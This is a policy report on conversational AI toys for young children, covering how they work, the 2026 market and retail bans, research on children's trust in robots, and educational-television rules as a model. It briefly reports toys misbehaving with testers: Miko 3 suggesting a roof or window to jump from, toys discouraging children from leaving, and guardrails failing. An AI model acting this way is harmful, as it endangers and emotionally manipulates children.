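# What Conversational AI Products for Young Children Should Be Permitted to Teach

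## What AI toys are and how they teach

An AI toy is a physical toy that uses a language model to answer a child aloud. A language model is a program that has learned, from enormous quantities of text, to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, is the best-known product that uses one. Most AI toys are stuffed animals, dolls or small robots. They usually need an internet connection because the model runs on a company's servers, and the toy holds little more than a microphone and a loudspeaker. Some sellers list a minimum age of three. Children of three or four ask about everything from volcanoes to dead grandparents and can't look up the answers, so it matters what the toy tells them and who decided what it would say.

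### One question, from microphone to voice

When a four-year-old asks a plush bear, "Do you believe in God?", the bear records the question and sends it over Wi-Fi to a server, where speech-recognition software turns it into text. Children's speech is harder to recognize than adults'. Reddy, of the speech company ToyTalk, told Communications of the ACM about a decade ago that children have higher voices, stutter, repeat themselves and use different words, and that his company had to collect its own library of children's speech because nobody had built recognition software for them. The technology has improved a great deal since then, but if the software mistakes "God" for "dog," the bear will still give an answer about dogs.

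The toy company's software then combines the child's words with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company has written for the model. For a hypothetical toy bear, the prompt might read, "You are Bramble, a friendly bear. You are talking to a four-year-old child. Keep your answers short. Avoid violence, romance and religion." The software usually adds the earlier part of the conversation and sends everything to the language model as one long text. The model then writes a continuation one fragment at a time. It chooses each fragment partly by chance, so the same question may get a different answer tomorrow.

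A filter may check the answer before the child hears it. The filter can be a list of banned words or a second model that evaluates what the first one wrote. If the answer fails the check, the software substitutes a stock line, such as "Let's talk about something else!" A company can also skip the filter and rely on the system prompt and the model's training. Finally, a speech synthesizer reads the text aloud with the character's pitch and warmth.

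The maker of the toy can intervene at almost every point along this path. It picks the model, writes the system prompt, sets the filter and chooses the voice, and it can change all of them after the sale. Curio (2026), a Californian maker of talking plush toys, presents this as a strength because a toy may gain features it lacked when new. Verghese (2026), writing for the American children's advocacy group Fairplay in *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition*, sees it as a reason for alarm because a toy that behaves well now could behave differently after an update. Anyone who approves such a toy is therefore approving software that may be replaced within months.

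The model's supplier influences what a toy says before the toy's maker writes a system prompt. The supplier's training determines how the model talks and what it declines to discuss when the system prompt doesn't cover a subject. If a teddy bear's maker never thought about God, the child hears whatever the training made likely, and the supplier probably had adults in mind. The supplier can also cut off a toy's access to the model. In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that tests toys every year, reported in Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, that AI toys could hold disturbing conversations. OpenAI then suspended FoloToy, the Singapore company that makes one of them, the Kumma teddy bear, and said that its rules apply to every developer, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025).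 Some companies make both the toy and the model. Miko, an Indian robot maker, told reporters that it uses its own conversational model, according to NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*.

Parents have the least say in what AI toys teach. NewsNation reported that Curio encourages them to monitor conversations and choose among its controls, and *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that the owner of a Miko 3 robot can switch the chatbot off entirely. These measures let parents monitor or stop the chatbot, but not decide what it will say about God, for example. Buyers also have little information when they choose a toy. Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* asks the companies to be open about their product design, data practices and safety testing.

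### Hello Barbie, whose lines anyone could read

In 2015, a parent could look up a toy's answer to the same question. Mattel, the American company that owns Barbie, began selling Hello Barbie that year at $74.99 for children aged six and over, according to TechRepublic's *Wi-Fi-enabled 'Hello Barbie' records conversations with kids*. The first steps were much the same as the bear's. The child held down a belt buckle, a microphone in the necklace recorded the question, and the doll sent it by Wi-Fi to the servers of ToyTalk, Mattel's partner, where software turned it into text. Then, in a much simpler process than a language model's, the software chose a reply from thousands of lines that writers at the two companies had scripted, and the doll played it, all in less than a second, according to the Irish Examiner's *Now I have a brain*.

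Hello Barbie had about 8,000 lines. When a child brought up something the writers had not foreseen, the doll returned to subjects it had lines for, according to Engadget's *Hello Barbie has some career advice for your child* (2015). ToyTalk's head, Jacob, said in CBS News' *56 Years After Creation, Barbie Finally Finds Her Voice*, "Everything the character says is written by the writing teams".

The Week's *Coming soon* reports one of those lines, the planned reply to a child who asks whether Barbie believes in God: "I think a person's beliefs are very personal to them." A parent might dislike that answer but could find it before buying the doll, because TechRepublic pointed its readers to more than 260 pages of dialogue. A person could read all of it in a weekend and mark the objectionable parts.

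A person had written each of the toy's recorded replies, and another person could object to them. This was an imperfect safeguard because ToyTalk could update the replies after the toy was sold (KUNC, *Hello, Barbie! What Do You Want To Talk About Today?*, 2015). A script also cannot show how often the software will pick a harmless line at the wrong moment.

Nobody, including the maker, can read everything a toy bear that runs on a language model will teach before it is sold, because most of its lessons don't exist until it talks with a child. The nearest things to a full record are the system prompt, which shows what the maker intended, and transcripts of test conversations, which show what the model did in those tests.

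### Four ways a toy teaches

In this report, teaching includes any lasting influence on what a child thinks is good, right, true or normal. A talking toy can have that influence through what it says, how it says it, how it describes itself and what it leaves unsaid.

Statements are the easiest form of teaching to recognise. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reported that AI toys gave testers wrong answers about history and science. Common Sense Media, the American non-profit that ran the tests, observed that such toys sound authoritative even when they are wrong. Advice is also a kind of statement. Education Week reported that when a tester posing as a child asked Miko 3 for a good place to jump from, the robot suggested "Your roof or a window" and told the child to be safe.

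A toy's manner is harder to regulate, because it can teach a lesson that the toy never states. In 2025, PIRG's testers found that two toys sometimes discouraged them from leaving when they said they had to go (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). A child who hears this every evening may conclude that leaving a friend is unkind, or that friends make leaving difficult, even if the toy never mentions friendship. Makers can apparently reduce this behavior. A year later, PIRG found Miko 3 less likely to protest at the end of a conversation, according to Giella.

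Children also learn from what a toy says about itself. Miko markets its robot as a "companion" that helps children express their feelings. Suppose a child asks a bear whether it is real, and the bear replies, "I'm your friend and I missed you." The bear claims a relationship, a memory and an emotion. The reply "I'm a toy with a computer that helps me talk" is almost as short and gives the child quite a different idea of what the bear is.

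A toy can also teach through the subjects it will not discuss. Hello Barbie had a planned reply for a child who reported bullying, which was that this sounded like something to talk to a grown-up about. That refusal is useful because it sends the child to someone who can help. Her reply about God implies that belief is a private matter, a claim many devout parents would reject, even though the reply looks like an attempt to stay neutral. Changing the subject doesn't solve the problem either. A bear that will chat about dinosaurs, breakfast and the moon, but changes the subject every time God comes up, may teach a child that God is something people don't mention.

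A maker who lists forbidden statements has dealt with only part of the problem, because a toy bear can keep to the list and still act sulky at bedtime.

### The market in late 2026

AI toys come as teddy bears, rabbits, pandas, cats, dolls, toy rockets, sunflowers and wheeled or desktop robots. Fairplay and its allies found more than 50 on Amazon's American site in autumn 2026, priced from $29 to $499, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). FoloToy's Kumma bear cost $99 and a stuffed panda from GoLabs cost $120. The chatbot in Alilo's plastic bunny costs $4.99 a month on top of the purchase price, and Common Sense Media (2026) found that some toys limit free use to 30 hours a month.

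Much of the industry is Chinese. China had more than 1,500 registered AI toy companies by October 2025, according to *The New Wild West of AI Kids' Toys* (2026), and a plush toy from the electronics company Huawei sold 10,000 units there in its first week. Miko claims to have sold more than 700,000 units in total. Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026), a survey released in January, found that nearly half of parents had bought such a toy or considered buying one. Because that figure includes parents who only considered a toy, it is a better measure of interest than of use.

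The ages stated for AI toys are inconsistent. Miko gives 5 to 10 for its robot, and Alilo markets its bunny for children as young as three. Verghese reported that many of the Amazon listings the coalition examined had "for kids 3+" in the title but an age setting of 16 to 18 on the same page. Little-known third-party vendors sold most of these toys. A rule that depends on the seller's declared age will be hard to apply when the seller declares two different ages for the same toy.

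The largest toy companies have moved more slowly. Mattel announced a partnership with OpenAI in June 2025, promising "age-appropriate play experiences" and expecting to launch a first product that year, as RTÉ's *Barbie-maker Mattel teams up with OpenAI* reported. In December it confirmed that it would release nothing from the partnership for the holidays, according to Tangermann's *As Controversy Grows, Mattel Scraps Plans for OpenAI Reveal This Year*. The first product would be for "older customers and families". A likely reason, according to MediaPost's *Mattel puts brakes on OpenAI collaboration*, is that OpenAI's service for developers supports users aged 13 and over. In January 2026 a California state senator wrote to both companies' chief executives to ask what they were planning (California State Senate, 2026).

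On 2 December 2026, Fairplay announced that Amazon had removed most AI toys for children from its site (Tangermann, 2026, *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*). Amazon now requires brands to get approval before listing an AI toy and to meet extra safety and privacy requirements, Giella found. Fairplay complained that a few toys had been missed and that nobody outside Amazon knows how approval will work. eBay followed Amazon on 4 December (Verghese, 2026, *Breaking News*). California and New York have passed temporary sales bans that start in early 2027.

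### Models for teenagers and adults, toys for three-year-olds

One plush bunny, listed on Amazon for ages three and up, connected to ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT's terms require users to be at least 13.

Someone who opens ChatGPT on a phone is a user and has to accept the age limit, but a toy company is a developer, which pays for access to the model and builds a product on it. A four-year-old who talks to a toy bear never opens an account or accepts any terms, because adults at the company do that. On 2 March 2026 PIRG published a report on this gap, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys*, by R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich. *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* (NBC News, 2026) summarised the finding that suppliers forbid young people to use the chatbots, while developers often face no similar restriction.

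Cross and Erlich signed up for developer access with Google, OpenAI and xAI and met "no substantive vetting" about whether their product was for children. Anthropic asked whether they planned to build something for minors, but they were still able to build a mock AI teddy bear on its platform, as well as on Google's and OpenAI's. According to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, the work took them about 15 minutes, and they needed only an email address and a credit card for access. Futurism's *Model Behavior* reports PIRG's broader charge that the leading companies do little to police what paying developers make.

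The experiment shows how few barriers to entry there are, but it is weaker evidence about which model any particular toy uses. PIRG counted more than 20 toys that supposedly run on OpenAI's models, but the count relies on sellers' marketing, and a vendor with no connection to OpenAI has an obvious motive to print "ChatGPT" on the box. Buyers cannot easily tell whether the claim is true, which makes it harder to hold a supplier responsible.

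Suppliers can reasonably argue that a model with a careful system prompt and a good filter is a different product from the chatbot that the age limit covers. PIRG found in 2025 that some toys behaved more appropriately for children than chatbots for adults did, although the toys' guardrails (the instructions and filters meant to prevent certain answers) could break down entirely. OpenAI can also point to its suspension of FoloToy, but that came after an outside group had bought the company's bear, talked to it and published the results. Park (2026), writing for PIRG in *AI chatbots aren't for kids*, objects that AI companies are outsourcing child safety to businesses the public knows nothing about, and the sign-up test suggests that the AI companies often know little about them either.

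Ten days after the report, a group of senators wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. In the letter, which Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published, they complained that sellers claim educational benefits for these toys without evidence and urged the commission to use its full authority against unfair or deceptive practices.

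## How far young children believe a talking machine

Sellers who call a talking toy educational and critics who call it dangerous both assume that the child believes what it says. How strict a rule needs to be depends on whether that is true. If a four-year-old gives a talking bear's remark about heaven about as much weight as a line from a cartoon, policing every sentence isn't worth the effort. If she believes it as she would her teacher, the company behind the bear has real power over what she thinks. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) warns that children who trust too much may keep false information that they don't know to question, while those who trust too little miss help that they could have used.

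### Two informants and a new word

Young children believe some informants more readily than others, for example those who have been right before. Psychologists call this selective trust and have a standard experiment for measuring it. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the classic version.

The child first watches two informants name objects she already knows, so she can tell who is right. One calls a ball a ball and a cup a cup, while the other calls the ball a shoe. Then the experimenter brings out an object she has never seen, such as an odd piece of plumbing. One informant calls it a modi and the other calls it a toma. The experimenter asks the child what she thinks it is called.

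Both names for the object are invented, so the child can't know the answer and has to go by who said it. Preschoolers side with the accurate informant more than half the time, which is more often than they would by guessing, and from about the age of four they choose between informants quite dependably. They also favour people who are older, stronger, nicer or more familiar, which is less reassuring because none of those traits shows that a person knows what an object is called.

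Experiments in which a person and a robot give conflicting answers measure which source children prefer. A child alone in her bedroom with a talking bear has only one source. Children who prefer a person's answer to a robot's may still believe the robot when no person is there to contradict it.

### When one of the informants is a machine

In *A Human-like Mind Improves Preschoolers Trust in Robots*, Brink and Wellman (2018) reported on 102 three-year-olds who learned the names of new objects from a pair of social robots or a pair of plain machines. The children trusted an accurate robot over an inaccurate one, and more so if they thought the robots had minds. According to the British Psychological Society's account of the research, children who learned from the plain machines noticed which one had been right but did not consistently go on to trust it. Three-year-olds seem to rely on a source's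 past accuracy more consistently when they think it has a mind. They are likely to respond to a toy with a face, a name and a favourite colour as they did to the robots.

In *People Do Not Always Know Best* (2023), Baumann, Goldman and Poulin-Dubois had a small humanoid robot called Nao name familiar objects correctly for Canadian preschoolers while a person named them wrongly. When both then taught new words, five-year-olds learned more of them from the robot, while three-year-olds accepted words from the robot and the person equally often.

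That even split may mean that the three-year-olds gave equal weight to the robot's accuracy and the human's being human, or many of them may have guessed. In a later study by the same researchers, *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026), the informants gestured instead of speaking. Three-year-olds noticed who was accurate but hesitated to side with a competent robot against an incompetent human. Five-year-olds sided with the accurate informant, even when the robot showed little sign of having a mind. Together the two papers suggest that between three and five, children start to give more weight to an informant's accuracy and less to whether it is human.

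Some research suggests that three-year-olds are less wary. Dolan (2024), in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, reported on research in which children aged three to six tended to believe robots over people when the two gave conflicting information. Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020), in *Shall I Trust You?*, found that preschool and school-age children gained, lost and regained trust in a play partner in much the same way whether the partner was a human or a robot. The evidence about three-year-olds is less firm than the evidence about five-year-olds, which is a problem because many of these toys are labelled "3+".

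A voice assistant is a useful comparison because it has no face or arms. In *Is the Device Always Right?*, Girouard and Danovitch (2021) introduced an unfamiliar assistant to children aged four to five and seven to eight. The older children trusted it for information about science and culture, while the younger ones trusted it for personal information about the researcher and credited it with more human-like qualities. The full paper, *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants* (Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, 2022), also compared the device with a human informant and examined what children remembered from each.

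The younger children's choice is odd, because personal facts about a stranger in the room are what a new gadget is least likely to know. Four-year-olds may have been treating it as a sort of acquaintance of the researcher. By seven, children have begun to match the question to the source. That skill matters a great deal when the machine is a toy. A child without it may ask a talking bear about both volcanoes and her dead grandfather, while a child who has it might ask the bear about volcanoes and her mother about her grandfather.

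Children seem harder to fool in other research with voice assistants. iPhone in Canada's *Study Shows Kids are Skeptical About Amazon Alexa's Answers* describes an experiment in which Chinese children aged five to eight heard a teacher and a voice assistant disagree about facts. For example, the assistant said Mars takes 600 days to go round the sun, and the teacher said 700. (It takes about 687, so the teacher was closer.) The children overwhelmingly sided with the teacher, even when the teacher was wrong. This loyalty to a known adult over a machine is comforting for parents, but it is hardly evidence that the children were assessing the answers.

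MIT Technology Review reported that children also ask voice assistants many questions about unicorns, Santa and the tooth fairy. The assistants are often programmed to say they don't know, which makes them seem less trustworthy to the children. A maker whose toy says it doesn't know whenever God comes up should expect a similar loss of trust, and might even welcome it.

### A robot that looks at whoever is speaking

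In *Young children treat robots as informants* (2016), Breazeal, Harris and colleagues tested whether children would believe a robot for a reason less sound than accuracy. They introduced 17 children aged three to five, at a preschool in the Boston area, to two furry robots called Green and Yellow. A person at a computer controlled each robot and followed a script. The robots chatted with each child and talked about their favourite animals, to which the researchers had given invented names.

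The robots differed in how well they appeared to listen. One turned to look at whoever was speaking. The other moved about as often, but at random times, and looked at the child only while the robot itself was talking. Neither had made a claim that the child could check.

Then the experimenter showed the child a strange animal, said she didn't know its name, and asked which robot they should ask. Fourteen of the 17 children chose the attentive one. Both robots answered regardless of the choice, one with "capy" and the other with "poba". Eleven children accepted the attentive robot's name for the animal, three accepted the other's, and three gave no answer or insisted on a different name. The preference for asking the attentive robot was statistically significant, but in a group this small the preference for its answer fell just short of the usual threshold.

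The children did not like the attentive robot any better. They shared their stickers evenly between the two robots and mostly wanted to play with both again "a lot". Breazeal and colleagues suggest that the children responded to the robot's attentiveness without being aware of it. If so, a parent can't learn how much a child believes a talking bear by asking whether the child likes it.

A toy that runs on a language model may have a stronger version of this advantage, since it replies to whatever the child has just said. Answering to the point may not have the same effect as turning one's head. But if any kind of responsiveness makes a speaker more believable, children will believe the toy partly because of how it converses, even before it has been right about anything.

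### Three robots and a line

Children sometimes say things they don't believe because everyone else has said them. The psychologist Solomon Asch found in 1951 that adults do too. He gave people the easy task of saying aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. When a group of his assistants had all given the same wrong answer first, participants repeated it 32 per cent of the time.

Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, repeated the test with robots. Of 60 adults, 20 answered alone, 20 after three people and 20 after three Nao robots. The adults followed the people but not the robots. The researchers then tested children aged seven to nine at a primary school in Plymouth, England, where 21 answered alone and 22 answered after the three robots. In 12 of the 18 rounds, all three robots gave the same wrong answer.

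Children who judged the lines alone were right 87 per cent of the time, and those who sat with the robots 75 per cent, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Children Are Susceptible to Robot Peer Pressure, Study Suggests*. When the robots had been wrong, 74 per cent of the children's wrong answers matched the robots'. Fewer than 74 per cent of these mistakes were due to conformity, because a child who misjudges the lines will sometimes give the robots' answer by accident.

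The published figures allow a rough correction for chance matches. Twenty-two children answering 12 rounds each gave 264 answers. About 65 were wrong, and about 48 of those matched the robots. If these children had made mistakes at the same rate as the children who sat alone, they would have got about 34 wrong. Each round had two wrong lines, so if those mistakes fell evenly between them, about 17 would have matched the robots by chance.

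| 264 answers on the rounds where the robots were wrong | Right line | Robots' wrong line | Other wrong line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from children answering alone | 230 | 17 | 17 |
| Children answering after the robots | 199 | 48 | 17 |

The robots therefore account for about 31 extra mistakes, a little under half of all the mistakes the children made with the robots present. That is fewer than one and a half answers per child out of 12. The estimate assumes an even split between the wrong lines, though one may have looked more plausible than the other. It would have to be far off to change the conclusion. After three robots had told them something plainly false, the children still gave the right answer three times out of four. Belpaeme, one of the researchers, was quoted in Smithsonian Magazine as saying that "they just followed the robots", but that doesn't describe what the children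 did on most rounds.

The effect was still real. On the six rounds where the robots were right, the children did no worse than those who sat alone, so the robots weren't merely distracting them. Vollmer and colleagues concede that the children may have been deferring to the adult who brought the robots in, but reply that robots usually belong to somebody, so children may feel the owner's pressure through them. Children would feel a good deal of that pressure from a toy their parents gave them.

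The experiment is weaker evidence about belief, because a child who names the wrong line aloud may know that it is wrong. The researchers did not test children answering after other children, so their results can't show whether robots influence children more than classmates do. They also chose seven- to nine-year-olds partly because younger children might not understand the task. A child at home usually has one talking toy, whereas these children faced three robots that agreed. Asch found that a single dissenter in the group cut conformity drastically, which suggests that a brother who disagrees with the toy could greatly reduce its influence.

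### Children with toys that make up their answers

The robots and voice assistants in these experiments said or did only what researchers had prepared, so a child could not lead Snap, Crackle or Pop off the subject. Toys that run on language models are not limited to prepared answers, and there is still little research on them. Spichak (2026) reported in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* that Cambridge researchers, who watched 14 children play with one of these toys, found only seven earlier studies on the subject, all from before the current generation of toys.

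*Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) describes two sessions that eight children aged six to eleven spent with Grem, Grok and Gabbo, three plush toys made by Curio, at the University of Washington in October 2025. The children began by asking the toys their names, birthdays and favourite numbers, much as they might ask a new classmate. When a toy said its number was seven, three children squealed and one hugged it. A boy called Logan (the names are pseudonyms) heard a toy say that it could not draw, and wrote this down as a fact about it.

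The children then tried to find the toys' limits. Joon asked harder and harder sums until the toy said it wasn't sure what he meant, and he cheered. Logan found it "weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12". Elias told a toy he was smarter than it, and when it agreed, he called it fake. When Logan accused a toy of being evil, it said that it was fun. He asked whether an evil person would say that, and it replied, "You got me there."

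The children did not seem to trust the toys blindly, but Logan, who cross-examined a toy about being evil, had also noted down what it told him about its drawing. A child can mock a toy and still pick up facts from it, and the study did not measure which of the toys' statements the children went on to believe. The children were also unusual because they belonged to a group that designs technology with adult researchers. They played in company, and adults sat beside them throughout. Dangol and colleagues warn against generalizing from a few children who used one company's toys for a short time.

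The researchers also saw children call the toys ugly and dumb and joke about throwing them in the ocean. The toys stayed cheerful and often apologized, and the teasing got worse. Another child would have objected or walked off. The researchers suspect that constant good humour could teach children that any treatment is acceptable, and they ask whether a toy should show some resistance. The worry is plausible, but the only evidence for it is that the teasing escalated during the sessions. Nobody checked whether the children were ruder to their friends afterward.

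In a larger study, *If My Toy Could Talk*, Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) worked with 76 children aged seven to nine at five American summer schools. Each child chose a familiar toy and used a program called ToyTalk (also the name of the company behind Hello Barbie) to give it a job, a personality and rules. A language model then answered in that character on a school computer. The researchers classed 61 per cent of the children's 2,539 messages as probes, meaning that the child was testing or drawing out some property of the toy.

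That figure overstates the children's suspicion because it counts questions like "What's your favorite food?", which a child can ask out of friendliness. Trick questions are a better measure of doubt. Nineteen of the 68 children whose conversations the researchers analyzed told the toy something false to see whether it would go along. One child said that the caterpillar in the picture book *The Very Hungry Caterpillar* ate two pears on Wednesday. The toy corrected this to Tuesday. The child then added a rule about correcting mistakes and tried the same false claim again.

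This is excellent practice, and the children's teachers had taught it through an activity called "AI Mistake Detectives". The activity encouraged the children to check answers against the book, and the program could deliberately add errors to a toy's answers for the lesson. With this teaching, some seven- to nine-year-olds could test the toy, though most of the children never set a trap that met the researchers' strict definition. We can't infer from this result what a four-year-old does without any teaching.

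The researchers found 58 episodes in which a toy failed to do what a child expected. In 36 of them, the toy had forgotten or contradicted something already established, such as its own name. Only seven concerned facts, and in all seven the child corrected the toy or restated the right answer. One child told it, "you're lying". Xiao and colleagues' young testers were strict about answers they already knew, either because they had invented them or because they had read the book.

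### From new words to right and wrong

The selective-trust experiment works because a child can recognize that an informant is wrong when it calls a ball a shoe. She cannot check claims about death or God, such as whether her grandfather is in heaven, so she has to judge the toy by its record on other subjects. A toy that is right about dinosaurs, the moon and 12 times 12 has a very good record. Selective trust therefore protects her from an informant that is usually wrong, but gives her little protection when one that is usually right tells her, in the same voice, something her parents think is false.

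The experiments described here don't settle this argument, though. They measured how children named objects, judged the lengths of lines and chose whom to ask. None compared a child's beliefs about God, her country or right and wrong before and after she talked to a machine, so anyone who cites them in a dispute about values is extrapolating.

There is some reason to think that a child who believes a robot about the name of an animal might also believe it about angels. Breazeal and colleagues cite earlier findings that young children accept what people tell them about things they can't easily observe, and one of their sources, by Harris and Koenig, deals with how children learn about both science and religion. To a four-year-old, germs and angels are both invisible things that adults talk about.

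When a toy teaches a child a made-up word such as "modi", nobody else in her life has an opinion about what it means. But she also learns about God from grandparents, songs, festivals and the way people behave at funerals, or from a nonreligious family that explains why it has none of that, so a toy's remark about God is one influence among several. What a toy says probably matters most on subjects her family has discussed least, and for a three-year-old there are many of those.

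Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, came closer to testing values than the other experimenters. They showed 96 children aged six to nine pictures of robots that differed only in colour, and told them that one could think and remember, another could feel love and tell nice from mean, and a third could feel hunger and pain. Half the children heard the robots give different names to new objects and chose which one to believe. The other half heard that each robot had given some stickers, toys or cookies to children who had none, and chose which one to copy.

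Children from about seven and a half preferred the thinking robot to the feeling one for learning names, but they showed no preference between the two on sharing at any age. This counts against the idea that children who trust a robot about facts will automatically follow its example on values. The feeling robot had no advantage on sharing, although children in the same researchers' earlier studies had rated it the nicest.

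The sharing task was weak, however. The children never learned how much each robot had given, they had to copy one of the two, and they only imagined the sharing, over a video call. The researchers urge caution about it. Children below seven and a half did not reliably separate the thinking robot from the feeling one even on names, so there is little evidence here that preschoolers treat what a toy says about facts differently from what it says about morals.

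The older children in the summer schools had moral standards of their own. Xiao and colleagues found that 41 of 71 children had written rules telling their toy to be civil, for instance by not swearing or bullying, and 27 had told it not to hurt anyone. A seven-year-old who has told her toy dragon not to be mean will probably notice if it is. But nearly every family shares these values, and the studies contain no example of a child defending a belief on which families differ.

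Almost nothing is known about how long any of this lasts. In the Boston preschool, researchers questioned the children within the same short session, and none could recall the invented names of the robots' favourite animals, though most remembered at least one fact about each animal. The children in Plymouth sat with the robots once. Breazeal and colleagues describe earlier work in which toddlers improved their knowledge of words that a robot taught them over two weeks, so repetition appears to help. A child who sleeps with a talking toy has far more time with it than those toddlers had with the robot.

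Good observations support the view that children are sceptical enough. Five-year-olds stop trusting an informant who gets things wrong, Chinese schoolchildren sided with their teacher, and American schoolchildren told the toy it was a liar. MIT Technology Review concluded from the research on voice assistants that children are far more sophisticated about technology than adults suppose. That may well be true of a nine-year-old who has had some lessons and has an adult nearby, and a rule that treated her as helpless would take away something useful.

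The most searching questions came from children of six and over, and children showed loyalty to teachers when a teacher was there to disagree with the machine. These findings don't describe a three-year-old alone with a talking bear well. Rule-makers should assume that children under about six will often believe a plain statement if nobody contradicts it. Whether they would also believe a statement about God or their country is a guess, which has to allow for parents being unable to answer remarks they never hear.

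## Choosing legitimate lessons: what educational television shows

If a four-year-old often believes her toy, it can teach her both useful and false things, so someone has to decide what it is for. American lawmakers made a similar decision about television. From 1990, they required broadcasters to educate children, but for the first six years stations largely decided for themselves what that meant.

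### When G.I. Joe was educational

The Children's Television Act of 1990 worked through broadcasting licences. When a station applied to renew its licence, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider how well the station had served children's "educational and informational needs", including with programmes "specifically designed" to serve them. Congress let the FCC define such programmes (Walsh, 1993). The FCC's first definition included anything that furthered the positive development of children up to 16 "in any respect". *Broadcast Services; Children's Television* (FCC, 1996), the order that later tightened this definition, calls it "very broad". The FCC also declined to set a weekly minimum for such programmes (Education Week, 1992).

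The Center for Media Education, an advocacy group, reviewed the renewal applications of 58 stations in eight states to see how they had interpreted this. The Christian Science Monitor's *'GI Joe' as Educational TV?* reported that stations had presented *The Jetsons*, *Super Mario Brothers* and *G.I. Joe* as educational. According to The Harvard Crimson's *A Smurfy Law* (1992), one broadcaster said the heroes of *G.I. Joe* "fight against an evil that has the capabilities of mass destruction of society", which showed "social consciousness and responsibility". The media watchdog FAIR reports that a Tennessee station claimed *The Jetsons* "instructs children about the world in the year 2000", and also recalls a claim that the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles taught nutrition.

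These filings may well have been lawful. *Most Cartoons Fall from the FCC's Grace*, in the Deseret News, reports that FCC officials argued at the time that the law was so vague that stations were within their rights. A child might even learn something about loyalty from *G.I. Joe*. But the stations already had the cartoons and wrote the lessons afterwards. Someone can find a moral in almost any story with a hero, and a company could similarly claim that almost any conversation with a toy bear "builds social skills".

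Television stations had little financial reason to air more educational programmes. The FCC explained that stations earned their money from advertising and that children's audiences are smaller than general ones. Educational programmes divide that audience further, because a lesson for a four-year-old bores a nine-year-old. Toy companies, by contrast, have a reason to call their products educational, because parents pay for the toy and the word helps sell it. A rule for toys therefore has to deal with an excess of educational claims, rather than the shortage of educational programmes that the television rule addressed. A legal duty to educate, copied from television, would only give toy makers another reason to make such claims.

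### What the FCC asked for in 1996

The FCC began to change its position in March 1993, when it proposed that cartoons such as *The Flintstones* should not count as educational. Its 1996 definition of "core" programming required a show to have educating or informing children as a significant purpose, last at least half an hour, run every week and air between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. Studies had found that stations aired about a fifth of their educational programmes before 7 a.m., when fewer than one child in ten was watching. A station that aired three hours of core programming a week could expect FCC staff to approve the children's programming part of its licence renewal without further argument.

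Stations also had to write down each show's educational objective, expected effect and target age group, and publish this every quarter so that parents could object while the show was still running rather than years later at licence renewal. The FCC cited research in support of aiming each educational programme at an age range of no more than three or four years, though it left the exact ages to the stations. A toy sold for "ages 3 to 12" would cover a much wider range.

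Another part of the order would be useful against toys that combine a little teaching with a lot of chat. The FCC refused to count entertainment as educational when it had only a "wrap-around" message, a moral added at the beginning or end to make the show qualify. A toy bear that plays a five-minute letter game and then talks about anything for an hour has much the same structure.

The FCC was much more timid about judging the lessons. It relied on broadcasters' good faith, declined to require that they consult education experts, and said that a show's topic or viewpoint had no bearing on whether it qualified. There were good reasons for this, since it would be alarming for a government agency to judge the morals of children's shows. As a result, though, the order could compel a station to state a show's purpose but did little to ensure that the show served it.

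In January 2001 the FCC reported in its *Staff Reports on Children's Educational Television* that stations were meeting the three-hour guideline. According to FAIR, researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center had found in 1999 that a fifth of the programmes presented as educational had little or no educational value. The other four-fifths had at least some, a respectable share for a rule that relied on good faith, though this doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the rule. Parents benefited less from the rule than the FCC had hoped. Jordan (2000), also of Annenberg, cited a national survey and focus groups in which parents did not know that the programmes existed or that they were meant to teach.

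The written objectives helped critics. Next TV's *D.C. TV Licenses Challenged* reports that when the first licences granted under the new guidelines came up for renewal, two groups challenged a pair of Washington stations over three shows. One station, WDCA, had said that its shows taught children to "get along with others". In Next TV's *DIC Defends Kids Shows*, the children's television researcher Dale Kunkel replied that a programme with "one violent attack after another" could not seriously be said to teach that. He could point to a contradiction because the station had named a specific lesson, whereas "positive development in any respect" would have been too vague to contradict.

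In 2019 the FCC loosened the rules. Core programmes may now start at 6 a.m., and a limited number of specials and other non-weekly shows also count as core, according to the FCC's consumer guide. The agency still relies on stations to judge in good faith whether a programme's purpose is educational, and the amended rule provides for official review "only as a last resort".

For toys, the useful part of this history is the written objective, which would work better as a condition for calling a toy educational than as a duty for every toy company. A company could sell a toy bear without stating any objectives, subject to whatever limits apply to all such toys. If it called the bear educational, it would have to publish what the bear teaches, to which ages and with what expected effect, before selling it.

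### How Sesame Street tested its lessons

A written objective shows what a producer meant to teach, but producers have to test a programme with children to find out what they learned, as the makers of *Sesame Street* did from the beginning. The non-profit Sesame Workshop has produced the series since 1969 for children aged two to eight. Its subjects are reading, language, mathematics, health, and social and emotional development (Kwauk, Petrova and Robinson, *Sesame Street*, 2016).

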